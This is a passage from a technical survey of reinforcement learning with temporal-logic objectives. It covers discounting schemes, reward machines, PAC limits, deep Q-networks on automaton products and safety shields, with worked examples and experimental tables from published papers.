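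*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) restates the theorem that some policy satisfies the acceptance condition with probability one exactly when, for every ζ between 0 and 1, some policy reaches the target with probability one. The automaton must be "good for MDPs", meaning that its nondeterministic choices never lower the best achievable probability. The LDBAs of Sickert and colleagues have this property. If no policy can succeed with certainty, ζ must be close enough to one, because otherwise temporary success makes bad policies look better. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that a sufficient threshold exists for each product, but the threshold depends on the environment.

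Waiting does not reduce the value in this reduction, so A has value 1 and B has value 0.5 for any ζ and any length of loop. The two-discount method gives the same values with γ = 1 and $\gamma_B$ = ζ. Bozkurt and colleagues nevertheless keep γ below one so that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. If a robot can stay in a room forever without reward, the equation for staying is q = q when γ = 1, and every number solves it. If the Q-table starts with 1 in every entry, Q-learning may never lower any of them. With γ = 0.999 the equation becomes q = 0.999q, and the only solution is the correct value, zero.

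In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin and colleagues (2023) discount only when the learner receives a positive reward. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, b visits are worth $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{b-1} = (1-\gamma^b)/(1-\gamma)$. Up to a constant factor, this is the probability of reaching Hahn and colleagues' target with ζ = γ. Like Hahn and colleagues' method, eventual discounting therefore ignores waiting times and requires a discount factor that suits the environment.

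### Average reward with memory

A method that works for every environment cannot rely on a fixed discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that no general translation from LTL to discounted rewards preserves optimal policies without using the transition probabilities. The paper uses the long-run average reward instead.

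A and B showed that averages alone are not enough. Le and colleagues prove a stronger limitation with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can wait at home, or drive to the station and back. Its long-run average reward is the same whether it makes one trip and then waits forever or never leaves home, because a single trip has no effect on an infinite average. So no reward that depends only on the current move can favour the correct behaviour, even if the designer knows the whole environment.

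Their solution is a reward machine, a finite-state device that tracks what has happened and gives rewards accordingly. Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then find parts of the product where the robot can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and choose one action for each state in them. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot is in such a part and takes the chosen actions. If the robot deviates, it receives nothing from then on. The actions must be fixed because a robot free to move between the charger room and another room might stay in the other room forever and still collect the reward. The average reward per step is 1 for loop A and 0.5 for loop B.

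If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition that has occurred in the product and updates the rewarded parts accordingly. A newly discovered transition gives a robot that has deviated another chance to earn rewards. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

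Because of this generality, the machine needs separate states for each possible set of observed transitions, and a product with 30 conceivable transitions has more than a billion such sets. When the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the Rabin automaton.

To learn from these rewards, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. Round k uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k, allows an error of 1/k and fails with probability at most 1/k². These bounds have a finite sum, about 1.6, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. Eventually the discount factor is high enough and the permitted error small enough that every successful round produces an optimal policy, but the learner does not detect when it reaches this point.

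The table compares the values that these methods give to the 10-step loop and the gamble. Only the order within each row matters.

| Reward | Settings | Loop A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per visit, one discount factor | γ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 4.5 |
| Average number of visits per step | None | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | γ = 0.999, $\gamma_B$ = 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
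| Target state (Hahn and colleagues) | ζ = 0.97 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | γ = 0.97 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Average reward with a reward machine (Le and colleagues) | None | 1 | 0.5 |

### What a finite amount of data can show

A user who stops training after a million steps needs a different kind of result, such as a PAC guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which formulas allow such a guarantee. In every finite MDP, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

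They prove that such a learner exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Avoid the hazard for the next 1,000 steps" is finitary, but G ¬hazard, F shelf and G F charger are not.

The proof uses two environments that differ only in which of two buttons is the right one. In both, the robot stands in a hall and must eventually reach the shelf. Each press of the right button opens the door to the shelf with probability p, and each press of the wrong button opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing only the right button succeeds with probability one, and pressing only the wrong one always fails. Until the door or the trapdoor opens, the robot has no evidence about which button is which.

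If p is one in a million, the robot needs about 3 million presses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a door open. To choose the right button with 95 per cent confidence it needs slightly fewer, because a guess is right half the time. Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples N is

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)},$$

which is about 2.3 million for δ = 0.05. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the numbers of states and actions stay the same. Since the learner does not know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment. It makes no difference if the learner can restart at will, or even sample any action in any state it likes.

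Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they give very slow successes almost no value. With γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 for reaching the shelf, the right button is worth only about 0.001 when p is one in a million. A learner that presses the wrong button loses at most that much, so it can still be within a permitted error of 0.01. The satisfaction probability doesn't depend on how long success takes, so the same mistake lowers it from 1 to 0.

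To extend the result to all other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that each has a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. For G ¬hazard, the robot can stay in a safe room for any number of steps and still break the rule on the next one. In a pair of environments, the decisive event can come after many repeats of such a pattern, as with the two buttons. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues convert the task into one with rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

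They also tested the algorithms of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the learners between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from near 0 to near 1 as samples increased, but smaller values of p required many more. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the theoretical minimum rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. A second environment, adapted from a case study by Sadigh et al., led to the same conclusion.

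The theorem is consistent with the results of Bozkurt, Hahn and Le and their colleagues, which apply in the limit of infinite training or when parameters exceed an unknown threshold. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted objectives are PAC-learnable once the parameters are fixed. If they are right, a learner could have a finite-sample guarantee for its discounted value, but the difference between that value and the satisfaction probability would still depend on unknown features of the environment.

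### Extra knowledge that restores a guarantee

The simplest way round the theorem is to add a deadline to the formula. If the task has no natural deadline, the designer can instead supply information about the environment, most commonly a lower bound on its nonzero transition probabilities. In the four-room building, this bound is 0.1, the probability that a door fails. If the robot takes an action 29 times and never sees a particular outcome, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the outcome is impossible. With a lower bound of one in a million, the same conclusion takes about 3 million attempts. The conclusion depends on the lower bound being correct, which the robot cannot confirm from its data. Algorithms that learn shields face the same problem.

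*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lists other quantities that can serve the same purpose. Perez and colleagues (2023) use the mixing time, roughly the time a policy needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, and Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use an expected distance. All of these quantities depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer facing an unknown environment has to estimate or assume them.

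Majumdar and colleagues proposed a learner with a "regret-free" guarantee in 2025. Regret is the total shortfall compared with an optimal policy, and in a regret-free method the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Palasamudram and colleagues consider this weaker than convergence to an optimal policy because it allows infinitely many mistakes. A learner that used a bad policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make only 1,000 mistakes in its first million episodes, but would never stop making them. However, a bound on regret can cap the total shortfall after a given number of episodes, which a guarantee of convergence in the limit cannot do.

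Palasamudram and colleagues study how to reach a target when the smallest transition probability is unknown. Their learner works in stages, each with a weaker assumption than the last. At stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least $2^{-k}$, and seeks a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best with a failure probability of at most $2^{-k}$. It runs simulations, estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy from the estimates. The assumption eventually becomes true and stays true, starting at stage 4 for the four-room building and at stage 20 for a smallest probability of one in a million.

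The permitted error eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, after which any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the learner eventually produces only optimal policies. Le and colleagues also prove that, with probability one, all policies are optimal from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe that earlier result as convergence in value only and present their own as stronger. The new result differs mainly in that it relates the stage at which the permitted error becomes small enough to properties of the environment, and it comes with an implementation.

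The theoretical bound on that stage is extremely cautious. For an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, whose transition probabilities are fractions with common denominators of at most D, the gap between two policies with different values is at least

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\;2^{-2|S|}.$$

The four-room building has three actions per room and D = 10, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. The permitted error first falls below this bound at stage 112.

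In practice the learner was much faster. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a version with practical modifications ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, and the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. However, one benchmark, Zeroconf, was not a real test, because even the best policy never reaches the target, which makes every policy optimal.

The learner also computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching the target. In an unknown environment, these bounds are the only available evidence of success. In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the bounds did not begin to converge until around stage 16. A user relying on the bounds would have had to keep training long after the learner had found the optimal policy.

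The method extends to LTL because a policy most likely to satisfy the formula can first head for the states from which success is certain, and identifying those states requires knowing only which transitions are possible. However, the method stores counts for every transition it has observed, so it suits only environments with a manageable number of states. Palasamudram and colleagues leave to future work a model-free version that, like Q-learning, would learn without these counts.

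## Training a deep Q-network on the product

Only seven pairs can occur in the product for the four-room building, so a table is enough. A robot that observes camera images or a continuous position needs a network instead. Its training follows the usual DQN procedure, with a few extra lines of code that run the automaton and compute the reward.

### The training loop

Each episode begins with the robot in a starting state and the automaton in its initial state. The program then repeats seven steps:

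1. Observe the environment state s and the automaton state q.
2. Choose an action a, usually with an ε-greedy policy based on Q(s, q, a; θ).
3. Carry out the action, observe the new state s′ and read its label L(s′).
4. Advance the automaton to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)).
5. Compute the reward r from the automaton state.
6. Store the transition ((s, q), a, r, (s′, q′)) in the replay buffer.
7. Draw a random batch of stored transitions and adjust the weights θ to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, q, a; θ) and the target y.

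The target is the one from ordinary DQN, with the automaton state as an extra input:

$$y=r+\Gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',q',a';\theta^-)$$

Γ is the discount factor that applies in the pair (s, q). With the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues, Γ is 0.97 in accepting pairs and 0.999 in the rest. If the robot goes east from (A, waiting) and arrives in (charger, charged), the reward is 0. If the target network's highest value for the new pair is 0.9, the target is 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.899. When the robot leaves the charger, the reward is 0.03 and the discount factor is 0.97. Because the discount factor varies, the program must store it with each transition or recompute it from q.

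The program must also handle two kinds of episode ending differently. Once the automaton is in "failed", no further reward is possible, so the target is just r. If the episode stops only because it reaches its maximum length, the run could have continued, so the target must keep its second term. Otherwise the network learns to undervalue good positions where an episode happened to run out of time.

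### One network or one per automaton state

The simplest design is a single network that takes both s and q as input. The program usually encodes q as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the current automaton state and 0 everywhere else. *Logically-Constrained Neural Fitted Q-iteration* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) instead uses a separate small network with one hidden layer for each automaton state. Neural fitted Q-iteration, a forerunner of DQN, collects a set of transitions and then trains on the whole set repeatedly.

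In their version, each network trains on the transitions that start in its automaton state. If a transition leads from automaton state i to automaton state j, the target for network i uses the highest value from network j. Hasanbeig and colleagues train the networks in reverse order, starting with the accepting states, so information about a reward can travel through a whole chain of automaton states in one sweep. In the opposite order, it would move back only one automaton state per sweep.

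They also tried a single network, with q encoded as either an integer or a one-hot vector, and report that it performed poorly. They attribute this to the encodings, which they say can introduce an order among the automaton states. This is plausible for integers, since 3 lies between 2 and 4, but one-hot vectors have no such order. They give no figures for these attempts, and later work trained single networks successfully, so whether to use a single network remains a practical choice.

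Training a separate network for each automaton state prevents an update in one state from disturbing the values in another. However, each network must learn the environment from scratch. The east door of A leads to the charger in every automaton state, but each network must learn this from its own transitions. Automaton states that the robot rarely reaches supply little data, and the 47-state automaton from Bozkurt and colleagues' nursery task would need 47 networks. A single network needs to learn where each door leads only once, but an update in one automaton state can disturb its values in another.

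*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2019) keeps the modular design but moves to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. A Q-network with one output per action cannot represent continuous actions, and dividing each control into steps makes the number of actions grow exponentially with the number of controls. The paper therefore uses an actor-critic method, in which one network proposes an action and another estimates its value.

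### Two experiments from 2018

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their networks on a simulated Mars rover, using maps of two canyons, Melas Chasma and Coprates Chasma. The rover could move in four directions or stay put, and each move covered a random distance of up to 2 km. In Melas Chasma, an area of about 457 by 323 km, it had to visit one kind of target and then another. In Coprates Chasma, it had to reach a single kind of target. Steep ground was unsafe. In the formulas, a rover that entered unsafe ground stayed there forever, so it could not reach a target afterwards.

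The comparison included a tabular learner that divides the map into cells as it explores, and fitted value iteration, which computes values at fixed points on the map. Each success rate comes from 100 test runs.

| Method | Melas Chasma: samples, success, training time | Coprates Chasma: samples, success, training time |
|---|---|---|
| One network per automaton state | 7,168; 99%; 96 s | 2,680; 98%; 166 s |
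| Table, cell resolution 0.4 km | 27,886; 99%; 1,732 s | 8,040; 98%; 3,666 s |
| Table, cell resolution 1.2 km | 7,996; 97%; 273 s | 3,140; 96%; 931 s |
| Fitted value iteration | 40,000; 98%; 4 s | 25,000; 97%; 2 s |

At a resolution of 2 km, the tabular learner never succeeded. The networks needed the fewest samples. Differences of one or two successes in 100 runs could easily be chance. Fitted value iteration was by far the fastest, but it must be able to sample the outcome of any action from any point on the map, which a real rover cannot do.

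The same experiment shows that a discounted value can be far from a probability. In Melas Chasma, the networks' policy had an expected discounted reward of 0.0203 and a success rate of 99 per cent. The table with the finest cells had the same success rate but a value of 0.0015. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, a reward of 1 that arrives after 37 steps is worth 0.02, so the value mostly reflects how long the rover takes. Hasanbeig and colleagues nevertheless interpret the higher value as a higher probability of satisfying the formula.

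Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) also chose the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a case study because the original DQN had failed to score in it. The player must carry out a long series of actions before the first reward. A temporal formula can give the agent knowledge that people bring to the game, such as the fact that keys open doors.

The master's thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Gao, 2018) used a single network with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and tracked the state of a Rabin automaton. The robot loses 1 point for each step, 10 for entering a bad state of the automaton, and 100 for making the formula impossible to satisfy. The episode ends as soon as the robot enters a good state, which teaches it to get there quickly but gives the network no experience of what to do next in a task such as G F charger.

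After an irreparable violation, Gao returns the automaton to its previous state and, like Sadigh and colleagues, resets nothing else. The printed pseudocode resets the automaton before it computes the reward, so the 100-point penalty would never apply.

Gao's robot moved on a grid of 10 by 10 cells and carried out the chosen action with probability 0.6. One task was to visit A, then B, then stay at T forever, while always avoiding C. When all labels were certain, training took 3 hours and the learned policy stayed away from C. In a second version, a visit to region C produced the label "C" with a probability of only 0.05, and the learned policy went straight through the region. It did so because a 5 per cent risk of losing about 100 points lowers the expected reward by about 5 points, the same as a detour of five steps. If a task requires the robot to cross C repeatedly, the robot is more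 likely than not to have broken the rule after 14 visits.

The method still produces a policy when the product has no accepting end component, a set of states where the robot can stay forever and satisfy the formula. Gao presents this as an advantage, and the products for both main tasks had no such set. In a finite product without one, every policy satisfies the formula with probability zero, so there is no satisfaction probability to maximise. The rewards can still favour policies that violate the formula less often, and Gao also describes this as the aim.

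Gao also compared the network's training time with that of an earlier method by Fu and Topcu, which searches for accepting end components. On the largest product, with 1,500 states, the network took 9 hours and the earlier method took more than 25 hours. A Q-table for this product would need only 7,500 entries, but the comparison does not include tabular Q-learning.

### Learning when rewards are rare

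The automaton keeps track of progress through a long task but does not make the first success easier to find. If a robot has to make 20 correct moves in a row, with four directions to choose from each time, random exploration succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until the first success, every stored transition has the same reward, so the network cannot learn which moves are better.

One remedy is to reuse each observed transition. The automaton does not affect how the robot moves, so the program can calculate what would have happened in every other automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this technique with reward machines and call the extra transitions counterfactual experiences.

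If the robot in the corridor with the shelf on the left and the desk on the right goes to the desk before it has been to the shelf, it earns no reward. The program stores this transition twice, once as it happened and once as if the robot had already been to the shelf, with the reward. Both copies describe the product correctly. The network can learn from them that going right after a visit to the shelf earns the reward, even though the robot has never visited the two in that order. Q-learning can use such copies because it is an off-policy method.

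With the 47-state automaton, one step in the environment would produce 47 transitions. Some may start from pairs that never occur, such as (A, charged) in the four-room building. These entries are harmless in a table, but a network uses part of its capacity to fit them. The technique also can't replace exploration, because a robot that never reaches the desk has no transitions from there to copy.

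Another remedy is to bias exploration toward actions that are likely to advance the automaton. *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications* (Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adds such actions as a third option in the ε-greedy policy. In the example with 20 moves, if half of all moves were chosen this way and were always correct, and the rest were random, about one attempt in 12,000 would succeed.

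To find such an action, the program counts how many transitions separate each automaton state from an accepting one, ignoring transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once. It picks a neighbouring automaton state that is one transition closer, then a location whose label triggers the transition to that state. For a robot in (A, waiting), the state is "charged" and the location is the charger room. A separate network, trained beforehand, outputs an action that leads towards the location.

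Wang and colleagues produce the training data for this network by dividing the map into 144 cells and simulating each of the robot's 23 actions 20 times from many starting points. They discard any action whose estimated chance of staying clear of forbidden cells is more than 0.1 below that of the safest action. From the rest, they select the one that leaves the shortest average distance to the goal. The method therefore needs a simulator or access to the real system before Q-learning begins, and it also needs the locations of the labelled regions, which an ordinary learner on the product does not.

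Wang and colleagues compared biased exploration with ordinary DQN and two actor-critic methods, PPO and SAC, on tasks in which a robot had to visit several regions among obstacles. All four methods received the same total training time. SAC did best on the easiest task. With 10 to 12 obstacles instead of 3 to 5, biased exploration had a success rate of 72.5 per cent in the training environments and 63 per cent in new ones, while the other three methods were near zero. On a task that added a fourth region and a rule about order, biased exploration reached 62.5 per cent in new environments after about 42 hours of training, compared with 22.5 per cent for ordinary DQN and zero for PPO and SAC.

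The hardest task included visiting two regions infinitely often. Biased exploration succeeded in 88.3 per cent of runs in the training environments but in only 42.5 per cent in new ones, and the other methods always failed. A run counted as a success if it reached accepting states twice within 500 steps without irreparably violating the formula. A robot that got stuck after the second visit would therefore pass, although it would not satisfy the formula.

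### Separate values for reward and safety

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses rare rewards and also handles safety explicitly. The method covers formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, such as G ¬hazard ∧ G F charger, but not F G charger, which has none.

The program first splits the transitions out of each automaton state into two groups. The labels on transitions to states from which acceptance is impossible define what the robot must avoid, and the labels on the other transitions define the robot's current subgoals. In the "waiting" state of the four-room building example, the robot must avoid "hazard" and its subgoal is the charger. The safety condition can change as the automaton advances, so the method can also handle a region that is forbidden only until the robot reaches its first goal.

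Each basic fact must also come with a number that measures by how much it holds. For "not in the hazard", this margin could be the distance to the hazard, with a negative sign inside it. The method learns two Q-functions. $Q^r$ estimates the discounted reward, and $Q^c$ estimates the smallest margin during the rest of the run. The robot takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose safety value exceeds a limit ℒ:

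$$\pi(s,q)=\underset{a:\;Q^c(s,q,a)>\mathcal{L}}{\arg\max}\;Q^r(s,q,a)$$

Manganaris and colleagues set ℒ to 0. If no action passes the test, the robot takes the one with the highest safety value. During training, it also takes a random action one time in ten without using either function, so nothing protects it from violations.

The target for the safety function is

$$y^c=\gamma_c\min\{c,\;Q^c(s',q',a')\}+(1-\gamma_c)\,c$$

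where c is the current margin, a′ is the policy's next action and $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount factor that rises during training. The more common approach adds up the costs of all future violations and keeps the sum below a limit. This requires the network to predict how many violations there will be, and the designer to choose a suitable limit. With the smallest margin, only the sign matters.

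Manganaris and colleagues deal with rare rewards by using hindsight experience replay, which relabels goals after an attempt. If the robot sets out for the charger but ends up in room B, the program rewrites the episode as if B had been the subgoal and rewards the steps near B. This works because the network takes the subgoal's position as an input and can apply what it has learned about one position to another.

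Manganaris and colleagues compromise between using a single network and using one per automaton state. All automaton states share a hidden layer, and each distinct safety condition has its own output branch. When the robot may choose between two subgoals, the program evaluates both and uses the higher reward value. When the robot must achieve both at once, the program uses the lower value. The network evaluates only the current subgoals, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Given a choice of two shelves, the robot may go to the nearer one even if only the other has a route to the desk.

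They trained a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged "ant" for 5 million steps each. One comparison method was a reward machine with counterfactual experiences and extra rewards for progress, in which a violation ends the episode. The other was the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step, and then plans which policy to use. The table gives percentage success rates for the point mass, quadcopter and ant, in that order, averaged over five training runs.

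| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| One goal, always avoiding a region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 60 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
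| Two goals over and over, always avoiding a region | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The new method clearly outperforms the Logical Options Framework when the task includes a safety condition, but the two do about equally well when there is no region to avoid. Results vary greatly between training runs. The 60 per cent success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is possible only if three of the five runs always succeeded and the other two never did. In the task that repeats forever, one complete loop without a violation in 1,000 steps counted as a success.

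In a further test, removing relabelled goals lowered the average success rate from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent over all tasks except the repeating one. Relabelling may therefore explain much of the lead over the reward machine, which did not use it. Another test, on tasks with a safety condition, replaced the smallest margin with a sum of costs. The success rate fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits.

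Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm with six joints, which had to reach three positions in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy moved the arm's tip in one of six directions at each step. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, which is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent. They then used the policy on a real arm in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. They report that this worked, but give no success rate.

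### Proofs for tables, experiments for networks

For finite MDPs, Manganaris and colleagues prove that both Q-functions converge with probability one if every pair and action receives infinitely many updates and every state has an action that passes the safety test. The step sizes must also shrink at different rates, so that the safety function learns fastest, the reward function learns more slowly, and $\gamma_c$ approaches 1 most slowly.

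Even if this result holds, it doesn't imply that the policy maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. The reward is 1 for each step in an accepting state, with a single discount factor of 0.99. This kind of reward favours gamble B, worth about 49.5, over loop A, worth about 9.5. The safety function does not rule out B, because a robot stuck in a room without a charger leaves the automaton in "waiting" and breaks no safety condition.

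The safety test has a similar weakness when outcomes are random, because $Q^c$ is an average. Suppose the smallest margin is 1 in safe runs and −1 in unsafe ones. An action that leads to a violation with probability 0.4 then has $Q^c = 0.2$ and passes the test. The limit of 0 guarantees safety only if the outcome is certain.

The update also does not always converge to this average. Suppose the current margin is 0.2 and the next one is 1. After that, the margin is 1 forever or −0.5 forever, with equal probability. The smallest margin is 0.2 in half of all runs and −0.5 in the other half, an average of −0.15, so the action should fail the test. The update first averages the two later outcomes, 1 and −0.5, to get 0.25. It then takes the smaller of 0.2 and 0.25, and the action passes with a value of 0.2. The order of averaging and taking the minimum matters only in a random environment, but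 the proof treats the two orders as equal there too.

The experiments also depart from the theorem because $\gamma_c$ starts at 0.80 and stops at 0.98. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable violation k steps away, where it is −1, the safety value is $1-2\gamma_c^{\,k}$. At $\gamma_c = 0.98$, this value is positive when the violation is 35 or more steps away and negative when it is closer. This is harmless if the robot can still turn back 34 steps before the violation, but not if it has already entered a one-way corridor that leads to the hazard.

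The other methods have less theory behind their networks. Hasanbeig and colleagues offer only experiments for continuous states, and they state in their 2019 work that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for such states. Gao argues from the reward design but proves no theorem. Wang and colleagues leave the link between reward and satisfaction probability outside the scope of their work. They even give a reward of 10 points for entering a bad state of the Rabin automaton, which a satisfying run may visit only finitely often. Their exploration method can be combined with other rewards, including those with a proof for finite MDPs.

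### How accurate the network would have to be

A designer might hope to transfer a proof from tables to networks by showing that the network is nearly correct. Suppose its estimates are within e of the optimal Q-function for every pair and action. The action that it ranks highest may then be worse than the best one by up to 2e, if the estimate for the chosen action is e too high and the estimate for the best action is e too low. The policy can lose this much at every step, so the discounted total is at most

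$$2e+\gamma\,2e+\gamma^2\,2e+\dots=\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the bound is 20. With a reward designed to approximate the satisfaction probability, all values lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1 and a bound of 20 is uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the estimates would have to be within 0.000005 of the true values. With γ = 0.99999, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, the permitted error is 5 × 10⁻⁸, slightly less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

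The loss can be about as large as the bound. Suppose the robot stands next to its target, and a step towards it is certain to succeed and has a value of 1. Staying put for one step and then moving is worth 0.999. If the network underestimates the value of moving by slightly more than 0.0005 and overestimates the value of staying by the same amount, the robot stays put. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never reaches the target. An error of about 0.0005 has lowered the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, and the bound for e = 0.0005 is exactly 1.

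A lower discount factor reduces the value of delayed rewards more, which makes the correct action easier to recognise. With γ = 0.9, the two values would be 1 and 0.9, and an error of 0.01 could not reverse their order. But the theorems that connect reward to satisfaction probability require discount factors close to one, and a low discount factor also makes the value of distant rewards tiny. In the rover experiment, an error of 0.01 would then be half the value of the whole task.

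In practice the designer doesn't know e. The program can measure only the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and only on the transitions it has stored. Even if this difference were at most 0.01 for every pair and action, the error in the Q-values could be as large as 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.999. The bound on the loss would then be 20,000.

The networks in these experiments often succeed because they only have to rank the actions correctly. An error that raises the values of all actions equally does not change the ranking, and if errors are at most e and the best action leads by more than 2e in every pair, the policy is optimal. The learned safety function, however, must be accurate near its limit ℒ. If its error were known to be at most e, setting ℒ = e would ensure that every action that passes has a true safety value above 0. No such bound is available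 for a trained network, so a reliable safety test must come from something other than the network's own estimates.

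## Shields that rule out every violation

A shield's safety test comes from a model of the environment instead of from the network. Before training starts, a program uses this model to work out which actions the shield must block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems.

### A game against the worst case

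The construction starts from two automata. The safety automaton encodes the safety part of the specification and moves to an error state as soon as a run violates it. The abstraction describes what the environment can do. It contains no probabilities or rewards, and one of its states can stand for many environment states, so it can be finite even if the robot moves in continuous space. The abstraction must be conservative, which means that it includes every sequence of labels and actions that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

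A program combines the two automata into a safety game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks a label that the abstraction permits, and the agent then picks an action. The agent wins if the safety automaton never reaches its error state. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment picks.

To find W, let Post(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow action a in state s. The program starts with $W_0$, the states that are not themselves violations, and repeatedly removes every state in which no action is sure to stay inside the current set:

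$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some action } a\,\}$$

When nothing more drops out, the remaining set is W. The shield allows the actions

$$A_W(s)=\{\,a:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}.$$

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls this the most permissive shield because no other shield that ensures safety allows more actions in any state. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation as working backwards from the unsafe states, and note that it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

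### Five cells and a pit

A robot moves along five cells in a row, with a wall before cell 1 and a pit at cell 5. "Left" moves it one cell, "stay" leaves it where it is, and "right" slides it one or two cells. Cell 4 is ice, and any action taken there slides the robot into the pit.

| Cell | After "left" | After "stay" | After "right" | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | Left, stay, right |
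| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | Left, stay |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | Left, stay |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |

The calculation starts with cells 1 to 4. The first pass removes cell 4 because all its actions lead to the pit, and keeps cells 1 to 3 because "stay" is safe in each of them. A second pass removes nothing, so W consists of cells 1 to 3.

In cell 2, the shield blocks "right" because the robot could slide to cell 4, where no action would save it from the pit. The robot cannot fall into the pit on the move itself, so a filter that checked only one step ahead would allow it and could leave the robot with no safe action. The shield would block the move however rarely the robot slid two cells, even if it happened once in a million attempts.

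A rule may also depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The safety automaton has six live states because it has to record the valve's recent settings. Combining these with 100 water levels, then adding one error state and one state for behaviour that contradicts the abstraction, gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. The learner's task was to save heating energy, which the abstraction leaves out.

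### Masking the network's choices

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this changes DQN. Random exploration draws only from the allowed actions, and both the greedy choice and the training target take their maximum over allowed actions:

$$a=\underset{a\in A_W(s)}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a;\theta),\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_W(s')}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

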